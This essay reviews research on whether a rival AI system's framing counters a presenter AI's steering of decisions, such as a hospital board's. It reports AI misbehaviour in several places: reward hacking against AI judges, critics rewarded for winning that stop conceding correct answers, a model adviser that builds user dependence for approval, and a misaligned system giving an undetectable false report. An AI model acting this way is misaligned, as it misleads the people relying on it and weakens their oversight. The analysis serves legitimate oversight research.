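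Being challenged led people to reject 13 more of every 100 wrong predictions, but also 8 more of every 100 right ones. From these figures, challenges should improve accuracy when the model is right less than roughly 62% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects one wrong price category may still pick another wrong one. In an earlier study that Tian and colleagues mention, Ma and colleagues (2024) similarly found that showing people evidence for and against several options improved their accuracy when the AI performed poorly.

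Participants also found the questioning system more mentally demanding, rating it 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for a recommendation. Of 102 people who had used the system, 75 said they would rather have had a direct recommendation. Some complained of too much information, and others said the system made them doubt themselves. Those who preferred being questioned liked having to think for themselves and feeling that the decision was still theirs.

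The reduction in misplaced trust appeared only among people who knew something about the housing market, had a degree or were very familiar with AI. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a board of specialists would benefit more from a challenge than the general public. But the researchers compared many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Whether an opponent neutralises loaded rhetoric

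An opponent can supply missing facts, but it might not protect a judge from being swayed by the other side's style. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, rhetorical devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

The 95% interval for this shift ran from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Separate estimates for the four types of device ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Each device was tested on only about 80 of the 369 readers, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The study therefore supports a general effect of loaded rhetoric but can't show which kind has the largest effect.

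The result probably overstates the effect the device would have against a live opponent. The opponent's speeches came unchanged from debates without the device, so the opponent could not expose the device or adapt to it. The researchers had also selected the manipulated debates for their effect on AI judges.

However, nobody adapted these debates to individual readers or trained a model to find the rhetoric that persuades people most. A presenter trained on thousands of human verdicts might have a larger effect. The experiment shows only that fixed speeches from an opponent don't fully neutralise loaded rhetoric.

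The verdicts were also barely more accurate than a coin toss. The 63% and 41% for the two speaking orders average to about 52%, assuming equal numbers of readers saw each order, as the researchers planned. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

The detective debates resemble rival framings more closely than the COVID-19 debates do, because both sides drew on the same true facts but differed in which facts they stressed and how they interpreted them. The side with the right answer had almost no advantage. However, the researchers had made the task hard by choosing, as the other suspect in each story, the innocent person whom earlier readers were most inclined to accuse.

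### Both sides from one system

A simpler alternative to a rival system is to ask the presenter for arguments on both sides. Tian and colleagues tested a version of this in their study of house prices. A fourth group saw the AI model's evidence for and against each price category, but not its prediction. When their first answer differed from the hidden prediction, these participants switched to the model's answer 39% of the time, compared with 41% for participants who were shown the model's recommendation.

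The model therefore steered people almost as strongly without recommending anything. All the evidence came from its own analysis, so readers could presumably tell which category it favoured. The steering did no harm here, because the model was usually right and both groups were more accurate than people working alone. But a presenter that supplies its own counterarguments could look even-handed and keep most of its influence.

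A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues also raises doubts about having a system help people check its own work. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Experts judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of these points was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

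Medical researchers have tried showing doctors two opposed explanations instead of one recommendation. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi describes a pilot study in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-ray images of the spine. The doctors first gave their own diagnosis, then saw two highlighted versions of the image, one supporting a fracture and the other supporting no fracture, and could change their answer. The system made each explanation as persuasive as it could, but not necessarily accurate.

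The doctors were no less accurate overall than they had been on their own, and the experienced ones improved significantly. Less experienced doctors became somewhat more confident but not significantly more accurate, which Fregosi suggests may reflect the effort of interpreting two explanations. The pilot is too small for firm conclusions. It also had no group that received a single recommendation or that looked at each image twice without advice, so part of the improvement could have come from a second look.

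*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a larger study of whether it matters that the opposing view comes from a separate system. Doctors and medical students diagnose five cases with a single recommendation, then five more with two competing diagnoses. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others get them from two systems that each argue for one. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the design.

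Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers ask participants how strongly the system steered them and whether the decision still felt like their own. Fregosi expects people to see disagreement between two systems as a difference between experts, and disagreement within one system as incoherence. But the researchers wrote all the AI advice in advance, so the study will show how people react to being told there are two systems, not whether a separately trained system would find better objections.

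### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, which researchers need to measure accuracy. The claims about COVID-19 were true or false, one suspect was guilty, and the houses had sold for recorded prices. But how someone describes a decision probably matters most when the answer depends on values. The hospital's board, for example, could agree on every figure in the record and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

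Debate may have helped on factual questions because judges had something to check. Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to classify the arguments, and both models found appeals to conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates, compared with 43% to 56% of the consultancies. In the detective study by Liu and colleagues, 242 participants explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that opposition helps most when it directs judges to evidence that can settle the question.

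A rival system could do the same for the factual part of the hospital's decision by pointing to the 5% chance of failure, which the board can look up. The experiments give some reason to expect a better-informed verdict in that case. But two advocates could then keep arguing with vivid descriptions of patients saved or lost without either being wrong.

Some studies come closer to choices about values, but they answer different questions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far AI systems moved opinions on British policy proposals, but each participant talked to only one persuader. Carro and colleagues also mention an earlier debate study of their own that used subjective questions. Such a study can show which side persuades the judge, but without an answer key it can't use accuracy to measure how well the judge decided.

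Experimenters can measure steering power without knowing which decision is correct. They could compare how often boards adopt the triage procedure after the presenter's most and least favourable descriptions, with and without a reply from a rival system. None of the experiments above did this. They also had most participants answer before reading any arguments, whereas a board would usually encounter the presenter's description before forming a view.

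Low steering power doesn't guarantee a good decision, so the experimenter could also ask board members beforehand how they weigh average results against the risk of disaster. The experimenter could then check whether their verdicts fit those answers better when they read both descriptions. Sniderman and Theriault used a similar standard when they compared people's answers with their political principles. This test works only if members have a settled view of risk, which they may not have on a choice they have never faced.

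## Independence and opposition are two different properties

In most of the experiments with AI advocates, the researchers gave two copies of one model different answers to defend. The copies were opponents, but both sides could leave out a fact that the model tends to overlook. A model from another company might include that fact and still reach the same conclusion as the presenter. A designer who wants a rival system to be both independent and opposed has to arrange each property separately.

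Two systems are independent if one is no more likely to fail in cases where the other fails than in other cases. A rival system is opposed to the presenter if its reward or instructions favour verdicts that differ from the presenter's recommendation. The table applies both definitions to the example of the hospital board whose presenter described a new triage procedure as "20 more lives".

| Rival system | Independent? | Opposed? | Likely response |
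|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the presenter, rewarded when the board votes against the recommendation | No | Yes | A forceful case about 170 deaths, drawn from facts the presenter also noticed |
| A model from another developer, asked for its own view | Perhaps | No | Often agreement, but possibly a mention of the ward trial |
| A copy of the presenter, asked to check the briefing | No | No | Approval or small corrections |
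| A model from another developer, rewarded when the board votes against the recommendation | Perhaps | Yes | A forceful case, possibly with facts the presenter overlooked |

If the presenter's model tends to overlook small trials, a copy of it will probably overlook them too, no matter how much it is rewarded for disagreeing. A model with different blind spots, though, has no reason to argue against a recommendation it finds sound.

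### What independence has to mean

The table has "perhaps" for models from another developer because models from different companies can still have much in common. Models with separate weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can descend from the same starting model, and companies that collect their training data separately can still draw most of it from the same public internet.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI systems may share: training data, model lineage, training procedure, surrounding tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Ghanem writes about software security, where one model may write a program and another look for its flaws. An established engineering standard calls a reviewer independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations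 could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

What protects the board is a difference in errors. Separate weights, data and developers help only if they lead to different errors. Ghanem shows this with a formula based on work by Eckhardt and Lee on software failures. Let *b* be the probability that the presenter leaves something important out of a given briefing, and *t* the probability that the rival system would fail to notice the omission. Both vary from decision to decision. The share of decisions in which an omission gets past both systems is

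average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the decisions that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. As an invented example, suppose that one decision in five is hard, and that each system fails on 5% of easy decisions and 80% of hard ones. Each then fails 20% of the time on average. If the hard decisions for one system were unrelated to those for the other, omissions would get past both in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of decisions. If the same decisions were hard for both, the figure would be 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%. The board would be more than three times as likely to miss something in the second case, even though the rival system is just as capable.

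A presenter and a rival system can miss fewer omissions together when their weaknesses are opposite than when they are independent. If every decision that is hard for the presenter is easy for the rival, and the reverse, omissions get past both in less than 2% of decisions. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can have this advantage over independent ones. A designer should therefore look for a rival that is strong where the presenter is weak, even if it is no better overall.

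### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

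Having the same developer explained little of this agreement, raising it by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

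Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. But errors in the key would have to be very common to explain agreement this far above chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They used a different measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their score is

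(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is zero when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive when they agree more. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A rival system that shares the presenter's errors may therefore approve the presenter's briefing too readily if it isn't assigned to oppose it.

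Both studies used models mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the trend may have changed since. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts, again with older models. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about real events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

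This correlation is high partly because both errors in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing and wrote about 50% for every question, each with a little random variation, would have errors correlated at nearly 1. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the models have the same blind spots. Better evidence for a shared leaning is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does mean that averaging the three models would help little. If their errors are equally variable, averaging reduces the variance by about 15%, compared with two-thirds for uncorrelated errors.

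### People make the same mistakes too

Human advisers may not be independent either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. On a million test inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. The experiment shows only that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task, though it is often cited as evidence about experts.

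*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The 48 programs came from models by several developers, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

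Combining the programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average, so the shared errors removed much of the possible benefit. A hospital board can't expect the same gain from two descriptions, because it has no majority to follow and often no correct output to compare them with.

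Like these programs, the presenter and the rival system also start from the same document. If the hospital's record is unclear about which patients the 5% risk applies to, two systems with nothing else in common may misread it in the same way. Buying the rival system from another company would not prevent this.

Since neither human nor AI advisers are reliably independent, Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from who made them. His measure compares how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. To apply this to framing, researchers could test the rival system on briefings where the presenter left out something important and on briefings where people deliberately removed something. In the example with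 shared hard decisions, the rival system would miss 65% of the presenter's own omissions and 20% of the planted ones, a ratio of 3.25.

The test's result could be misleading if the planted omissions were easier to notice than the presenter's own, because the ratio would then rise even without a shared blind spot. People would also have to decide which omissions matter, and they may overlook the same ones as the models.

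### Whether models choose the same framing

Two models can make the same factual mistakes and still describe a decision differently, or they can agree on every fact and frame the decision the same way, such as by leading with the number of lives saved. Shared errors are therefore only indirect evidence about framing, and direct evidence is scarce.

The closest test comes from creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest used many different, less common images. If choosing a metaphor is like choosing how to frame a decision, a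 second model would usually choose the same framing as the first.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the case that the answers are alike is weaker than this suggests. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The original study counted two answers as similar if their similarity score exceeded a threshold, but 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also exceeded it because they responded to the same request. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people might well choose rivers too.

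In the same study, changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. The less common metaphors had already turned up without a special prompt, so the models were able to produce them. This suggests that a designer could get a different framing by asking for one, even from a model whose first choice would match the presenter's. In that case, opposition would make up for some of the missing independence. But asking works only if the model can produce the alternative, and an option that both systems miss would stay hidden.

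*IssueBench* (2025) compared the stances in model-written texts on 212 political issues and found them almost identical across developers, but it did not measure how the texts described the issues. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) examined whether models discussed political issues in terms of, for example, economics, morality or security. The framing used by GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek varied by model, issue and stance. Neither study gave several models the same record of a decision and compared what they left out, which is the comparison a hospital board would need.

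A rival system that reads the presenter's text may also lose some of its independence. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between individual and group interests, worded in two logically equivalent ways. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under the other, though some families shifted more than others. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), ten models' answers moved, on average, towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The presenter's wording could influence a rival system in the same way before it writes anything, but the rival has to read the presenter's text to see what the presenter left out.

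### When models help to train their successors

Models could become less independent of each other as developers use existing models to build new ones. Goel and colleagues explain that having models label training data is appealing because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. A model that judges answers can also supply the reward during training.

Shared errors could spread through these judgements. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. If a developer uses those marks to reward a new model, training will reinforce the mistake. A presenter and a rival system from different companies could both pick up the error if their developers relied on the same older model for ratings or training text. AI-written training code seems a less direct route, because a bug is more likely to affect how well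 a model learns than which facts it mentions first.

This prediction about framing has not yet been confirmed, and it may overstate how much a model takes from its teacher. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, stronger models trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two models were good at different things, which gives developers a reason to use dissimilar models. Human writing was also already a common source of bias. Spiro found that the forecasting models' biases across five subject areas resembled the biases human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, although five areas are too few to be sure. Still, if each generation of models does learn from the last, a measurement of independence will go out of date whenever a developer replaces either system.

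### What a reward for winning teaches

Opposition can be useful even without independence. The clearest evidence is Google DeepMind researchers' study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgement determines another model's reward. A system trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found reward hacking on tasks without checkable answers.

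In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, a critic also wrote an objection. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the solver's reward, so one gained exactly what the other lost. The solver and the critic were the same model with different prompts, so the critic was a copy of the solver rewarded for opposing it.

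Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. This fits *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which found that training debaters to win helped their judge.

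The reward also made the critic less likely to concede that a solution was right, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. One told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution, and the other told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. After training, both versions behaved the same way, so an instruction to be fair is a weak safeguard when the critic is rewarded for winning. Both pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but they also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem.

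When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the true answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent. Rewarding a system for winning thus doesn't remove its ability to recognise right answers, but it gives the system no incentive to report them to the judge.

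These results come from mathematics, where every solution has a final answer that the researchers could check. Kenton and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to value judgements, where a judge would find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible argument. The hospital's decision about risk is a value judgement.

### The cost of opposing every decision

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics that were free to agree with the proposer and ran on the same model. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One instance of the model proposed an answer, and a second said whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

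Adding the critic made judges more accurate in three of the five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judges checked less themselves when a critic was present. One of them worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. A human board might also check less when it knows that a second system has examined the briefing.

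Elasky and colleagues found that critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8% to 10.7% of all rounds. The denominator includes rounds in which the answer was wrong, so the table converts their figures into shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Critic | Task | Correct answers it objected to | Wrong answers it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 3% | 51% |
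| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% |

Critics that were free to agree invented few objections, but they approved between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. In 85% to 100% of the mistaken approvals that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's setup of the problem and checked the answer within it. Another AI model classified these approvals, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human ones. A critic that only checked the hospital's average would make the same mistake. The experiment can't show whether a critic built on a different model would have done better.

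A rival system that must always oppose avoids this kind of mistaken approval, but it also argues forcefully against good decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 recommendations are sound. A system that opposes all 100 argues against 90 sound ones. Because it always objects, an objection leaves the chance that a given recommendation is unsound at 10%, and the board can learn only from the objection's content.

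Now suppose the system may agree, and objects to 5% of the sound recommendations and 60% of the unsound ones, rates within the range in the table. It would raise 10 or 11 objections, six of them justified, so a recommendation it objected to would have a 57% chance of being unsound. The board could give those few cases its full attention. But both systems would approve the other four unsound recommendations, which would reassure the board more than the presenter's approval alone.

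Forced opposition can also make a lopsided question look close. Koehler found this kind of false balance with economists' comments. A board that knows the rival system was required to disagree could discount the fact that it disagreed. But the board would still have to judge how strong the objection is, and a capable system can make a weak case look strong.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that critics be free to agree, and that developers reward them for objections a judge can check. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training with a critic did no better than training without one when draws were allowed. The studies don't conflict directly, because Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics. A critic that agrees when it should may be useful when someone is making a decision, while one that always objects may be more useful in training.

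Critics may also invent objections more often when a judge can't easily check them. On the logic puzzles, a false objection had to fit several worked examples, and critics seldom produced one. On the programming problems, a critic could misdescribe a program's steps and still sound convincing to a judge that didn't run the code. The hospital board can't look up whether a 5% chance of disaster is intolerable, so a rival system rewarded for winning would probably argue that point when the figures favour the presenter.

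## Whether steering power disappears or passes to the designer

The designer of a rival system decides when it may agree with the presenter and what it is rewarded for. These choices change what a hospital board reads and can change how it votes. A critic could therefore object that a rival framing only moves steering power from the presenter to the designer.

### The relocation argument

The argument has three premises. The first is that the board's verdict still depends on which pair of framings it reads. The second is that a designer sets the rival system's reward, instructions, information, place in the procedure and the list of decisions it covers. The third is that these settings shift verdicts in ways the designer can foresee. If all three are true, the designer can steer the board without writing either framing.

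There is good evidence that a board's verdict depends on which pair of framings it sees. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, strong arguments beat weak ones, so a designer who builds a weaker rival system will tend to get a different verdict. But if the board can settle a question by looking up a figure, it may reach the same verdict whichever framing led it to look. The pair probably matters most when the board faces a new choice about values, which is where supporters most hope rival framings will help.

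Someone sets up the rival system, but more than one person or organization may be involved. For a hospital's system, a developer might train the model, a contractor might write its instructions, and the hospital might choose which decisions the system covers. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) lists ways the operator of a recommendation system can influence its output, including the model's standing instructions, task prompts and examples. The prompts may reflect preferences that the operator never stated.

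These settings affect the verdict even if nobody thought hard about most of them. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) makes a similar point about local elites, who may dominate a town without being aware of it because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

The claim about foreseeable effects holds for only some settings. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested an AI agent that argued for a particular outcome. Giving the agent personal context about the user changed people's decisions, but matching the user's conversational style had no statistically significant effect. Kenton and colleagues gave their critics instructions that made no lasting difference once training rewarded winning, so a designer who relied on them would have had little influence.

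Foresight matters because it separates power from luck. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses Brian Barry's definition of power as a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction he wants. Someone who would have got what he wanted anyway is merely lucky. By this standard, a designer whose settings change verdicts unpredictably affects the board but has no power over it.

The designer may also fail to control the rival system. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models how much discretion and information to give an AI system that may not share its user's aims. In one example, the 40% of patients with a certain trait all need a treatment, and no one else does. A misaligned system could report that everyone who needs treatment is among the other 60%. Two-thirds of that group would then seem to need it, so a hospital that believed the report might treat that whole group and miss everyone who was ill. The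 report still implies that 40% of patients need treatment, so the hospital can't detect the lie from what it already knows. If a rival system misled its designer in this way, the steering power would pass to the system.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a presenter writing alone can move the chance of approval between 30% and 70%, which gives it a steering power of 40 points. When a rival system with standard instructions answers it, the presenter can only move the chance between 45% and 55%, so its steering power falls to 10 points.

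With the presenter's description held at its most favourable, the designer can choose among three sets of instructions for the rival system. All three are permissible because they lead the system to write only true sentences supported by the record. Approval is 41% if the instructions are to stress the worst outcome, 55% under the standard instructions, and 62% if the instructions are to question the evidence without mentioning deaths. The designer's steering power is therefore 21 percentage points, the difference between the highest and lowest approval.

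Steering power has shrunk overall, and some of it has passed to the designer. The presenter's range has fallen from 40 points to 10, while the designer's has risen from 0 to 21. This pattern isn't guaranteed, since the two ranges don't have to add up to a fixed total and different instructions could have given the designer 5 points or 50.

The next table adds the assumption that the presenter's wording makes the same 10-point difference under each set of instructions.

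| Instructions to the rival system | Approval with the presenter's least favourable description | Approval with its most favourable description |
|---|---|---|
| Stress the worst outcome | 31% | 41% |
| Write the strongest alternative the record supports | 45% | 55% |
| Question the evidence without mentioning deaths | 52% | 62% |

A party that controlled both systems could move approval between 31% and 62%, a range of 31 points. If the presenter's developer also designed the rival system, adding the rival would narrow the original 40-point range by only 9 points. The board would still see two opposed descriptions and might think it had heard both sides.

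These ranges assume that the designer knows what each set of instructions does. A designer who picked one at random would get 52.7% approval on average, whether it wanted the procedure approved or rejected. But the designer could soon learn what each set does by testing it. With about 100 test readers per set, approval rates of 41% and 62% would differ by three standard errors. Separating 55% from 62% equally well would take about 900 readers per set, which a company with many customers could manage.

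The designer's 21 points also depend on the presenter not reacting. In the model of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser that expects a second recommendation from an AI system shifts its own in the opposite direction. Suppose the board averages two recommended probabilities and the presenter wants a result of 60%. If the presenter expects the rival system to recommend 40%, it will recommend 80%. A presenter that could always do this would fully cancel the designer's tilt, but one limited to true statements would eventually be unable to shift its recommendation far enough. In the model, the adviser has little reason to adjust when people rarely consult the second system, and adjusting achieves less when people give that system more weight.

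The designer also gains power by choosing which decisions get a rival framing, which a calculation for one decision leaves out. Suppose the board votes on 50 proposals to expand services and 50 to cut them, and the presenter recommends them all. With the same numbers, 70% pass without a rival framing and 55% pass with one. If the designer covers only the expansions, 27.5 expansions and 35 cuts will pass on average. The designer would have favoured cuts even if every rival framing was fair, whereas covering all the proposals or none would treat both kinds alike.

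Something similar happens in politics. Schattschneider's *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) gives the example of opponents of public housing who pushed for local referendums on housing projects. He regards this as an attempt to manipulate how visible the policy was.

### Does it matter that the power has moved?

A defender of rival framings could accept these calculations but reply that a designer who must fix the settings before seeing any decisions can steer only coarsely. This is a good reply if the designer prefers some proposals to others. Suppose it wants half of the proposals to pass and half to fail. If it can change the instructions for each proposal, it gets 62% approval for those it likes and 41% for those it dislikes. If it must use the same instructions for every proposal, the most favourable set raises approval from 55% to 62% for both kinds, so it loses as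 much on the proposals it dislikes as it gains on those it likes.

Early commitment restrains a designer much less when the aim is general, such as more approvals or fewer risks. A rise in the approval rate from 55% to 62% would probably go unnoticed in any one boardroom, but over 10,000 decisions it would produce 700 more approvals. A designer could also commit in advance to a conditional rule, such as stressing deaths whenever a proposal would replace a particular supplier's equipment, which would let the system target decisions the designer had never seen.

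The cost of many small tilts can also exceed their sum, because one bad decision may leave worse options for the next. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a person who follows an AI adviser's directions a fraction *ε* of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If each round is worth at most 1 and the person discounts each later round by a factor *γ*, the value the adviser can take away is at most

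*ε* / (1 − *γ*)².

The person can have at most 1 / (1 − *γ*), so the share at risk is at most *ε* / (1 − *γ*). With *γ* at 0.95, an adviser that the person follows only 1% of the time could take away up to 20% of that maximum. This is a worst case, and the model contains no rival adviser.

In Oberman's model, the adviser can also increase its own influence. Reliance changes from one round to the next according to

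*ε*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how much a message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and people who rely on the adviser more approve of its answers more. It can therefore pay to give slightly less useful answers that build dependence. In Oberman's numerical example, *η* is 0.01 for such answers and reliance doesn't fade. With *γ* at 0.95, his formulas imply that an adviser starting from zero would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed it about 47% of the time. If a reset wiped out the accumulated reliance every 15 rounds, building it would never pay, but with 16 rounds it would.

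If the designer rewards the rival system when the board finds it helpful, that could create the same incentive. Committing to the settings in advance would then not determine how much influence the system eventually has. Oberman shows that a check made only at deployment can't prevent this, because the interaction changes the quantity that the inspector certified.

Defenders can also argue that divided power is safer than concentrated power. Neither the presenter nor the designer has the 40 points that the presenter had alone, and if they want different things, each limits the other. But this argument covers only one decision at a time. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) distinguishes the weight of power, meaning how strongly it affects what people value, from its domain, or how many people it affects. For example, 1,000 hospitals might buy their presenters from 20 companies,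 each supplying 50 hospitals, and all use the same rival system. Before the rival system arrived, each company had 40 points of steering power at its 50 hospitals. Now a single designer has 21 points at all 1,000, so power over the whole hospital system is more concentrated even though power over each decision is more divided.

The division also has to be real. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) quotes James Madison's argument at the 1787 American constitutional convention that an executive who needed the legislature's approval for reappointment could not be independent of it. A company that makes rival systems would be in the same position if the presenter's developer decided whether to renew its contract.

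A third reply is that people can hold a human designer to account, but can't punish or question a model in the same way. The presenter has human developers too, so this favours the remedy only if the designer's influence is easier to trace than theirs. It is somewhat easier, because an auditor can read the rival system's instructions, while the presenter's slant may be an unintended by-product of training. An auditor would learn less from a reward formula, since its effect depends on what the system learned from it.

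Someone must also notice the tilt, and a hospital couldn't rely on satisfaction surveys or complaints to reveal it, because the personal context in *Annie, Are You Okay?* changed people's decisions without a corresponding change in how they rated the agent. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends measuring influence directly, for example by recording people's initial judgements and how far they move. It also warns that a record of initial positions can be used to persuade people, since it shows who has the most room to move. If the designer kept the board members' initial votes, which were recorded to expose its influence, it could use them to steer the members.

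### Options that neither description mentions

The calculations so far take the board's options as given, although neither description of the triage procedure mentions the ward trial. Schattschneider argued that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He contrasted political conflict with a college debate, where the opponents agree on the issues in advance. Two AI systems that argue over a fixed pair of options are much closer to the college debate.

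Steering power over a given verdict can fail to capture influence over which options the board considers. Suppose neither the presenter nor the designer can change the chance of adoption by one point, but most of the board would have chosen the ward trial if anyone had mentioned it. Both would have zero steering power, yet whoever wrote the list of options would have determined the result.

In Riker's account, the alternatives considered in a decision are only some of the feasible ones, which are only some of the possible ones. The ward trial is feasible but not considered. Riker coined the word "heresthetics" for the art of influencing a group decision by changing the conditions of choice, for instance by inventing or removing alternatives. His example is how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 decided the method of selecting the president. The delegates adopted election by the national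 legislature three times and included it in the next-to-last draft, but its opponents kept inventing substitutes until one won.

A rival system that could add options might rescue the ward trial in the same way. But its designer would gain another kind of power, as the following made-up example of a nine-member board shows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
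| 3 doctors | Adopt | Trial | Keep the old procedure |
| 3 managers | Trial | Keep the old procedure | Adopt |
| 3 patient representatives | Keep the old procedure | Adopt | Trial |

The patient representatives like the trial least because it would treat patients differently depending on their ward. The board now prefers adoption to the trial, the trial to the old procedure, and the old procedure to adoption, each by six votes to three. If it first votes between adoption and the old procedure and then compares the winner with the trial, the trial wins. If it first votes between the trial and the old procedure, adoption wins the second vote. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome without changing anybody's mind. Many boards won't have preferences like these, but Riker thinks such cycles are almost certain when a decision allows for several standards of judgement.

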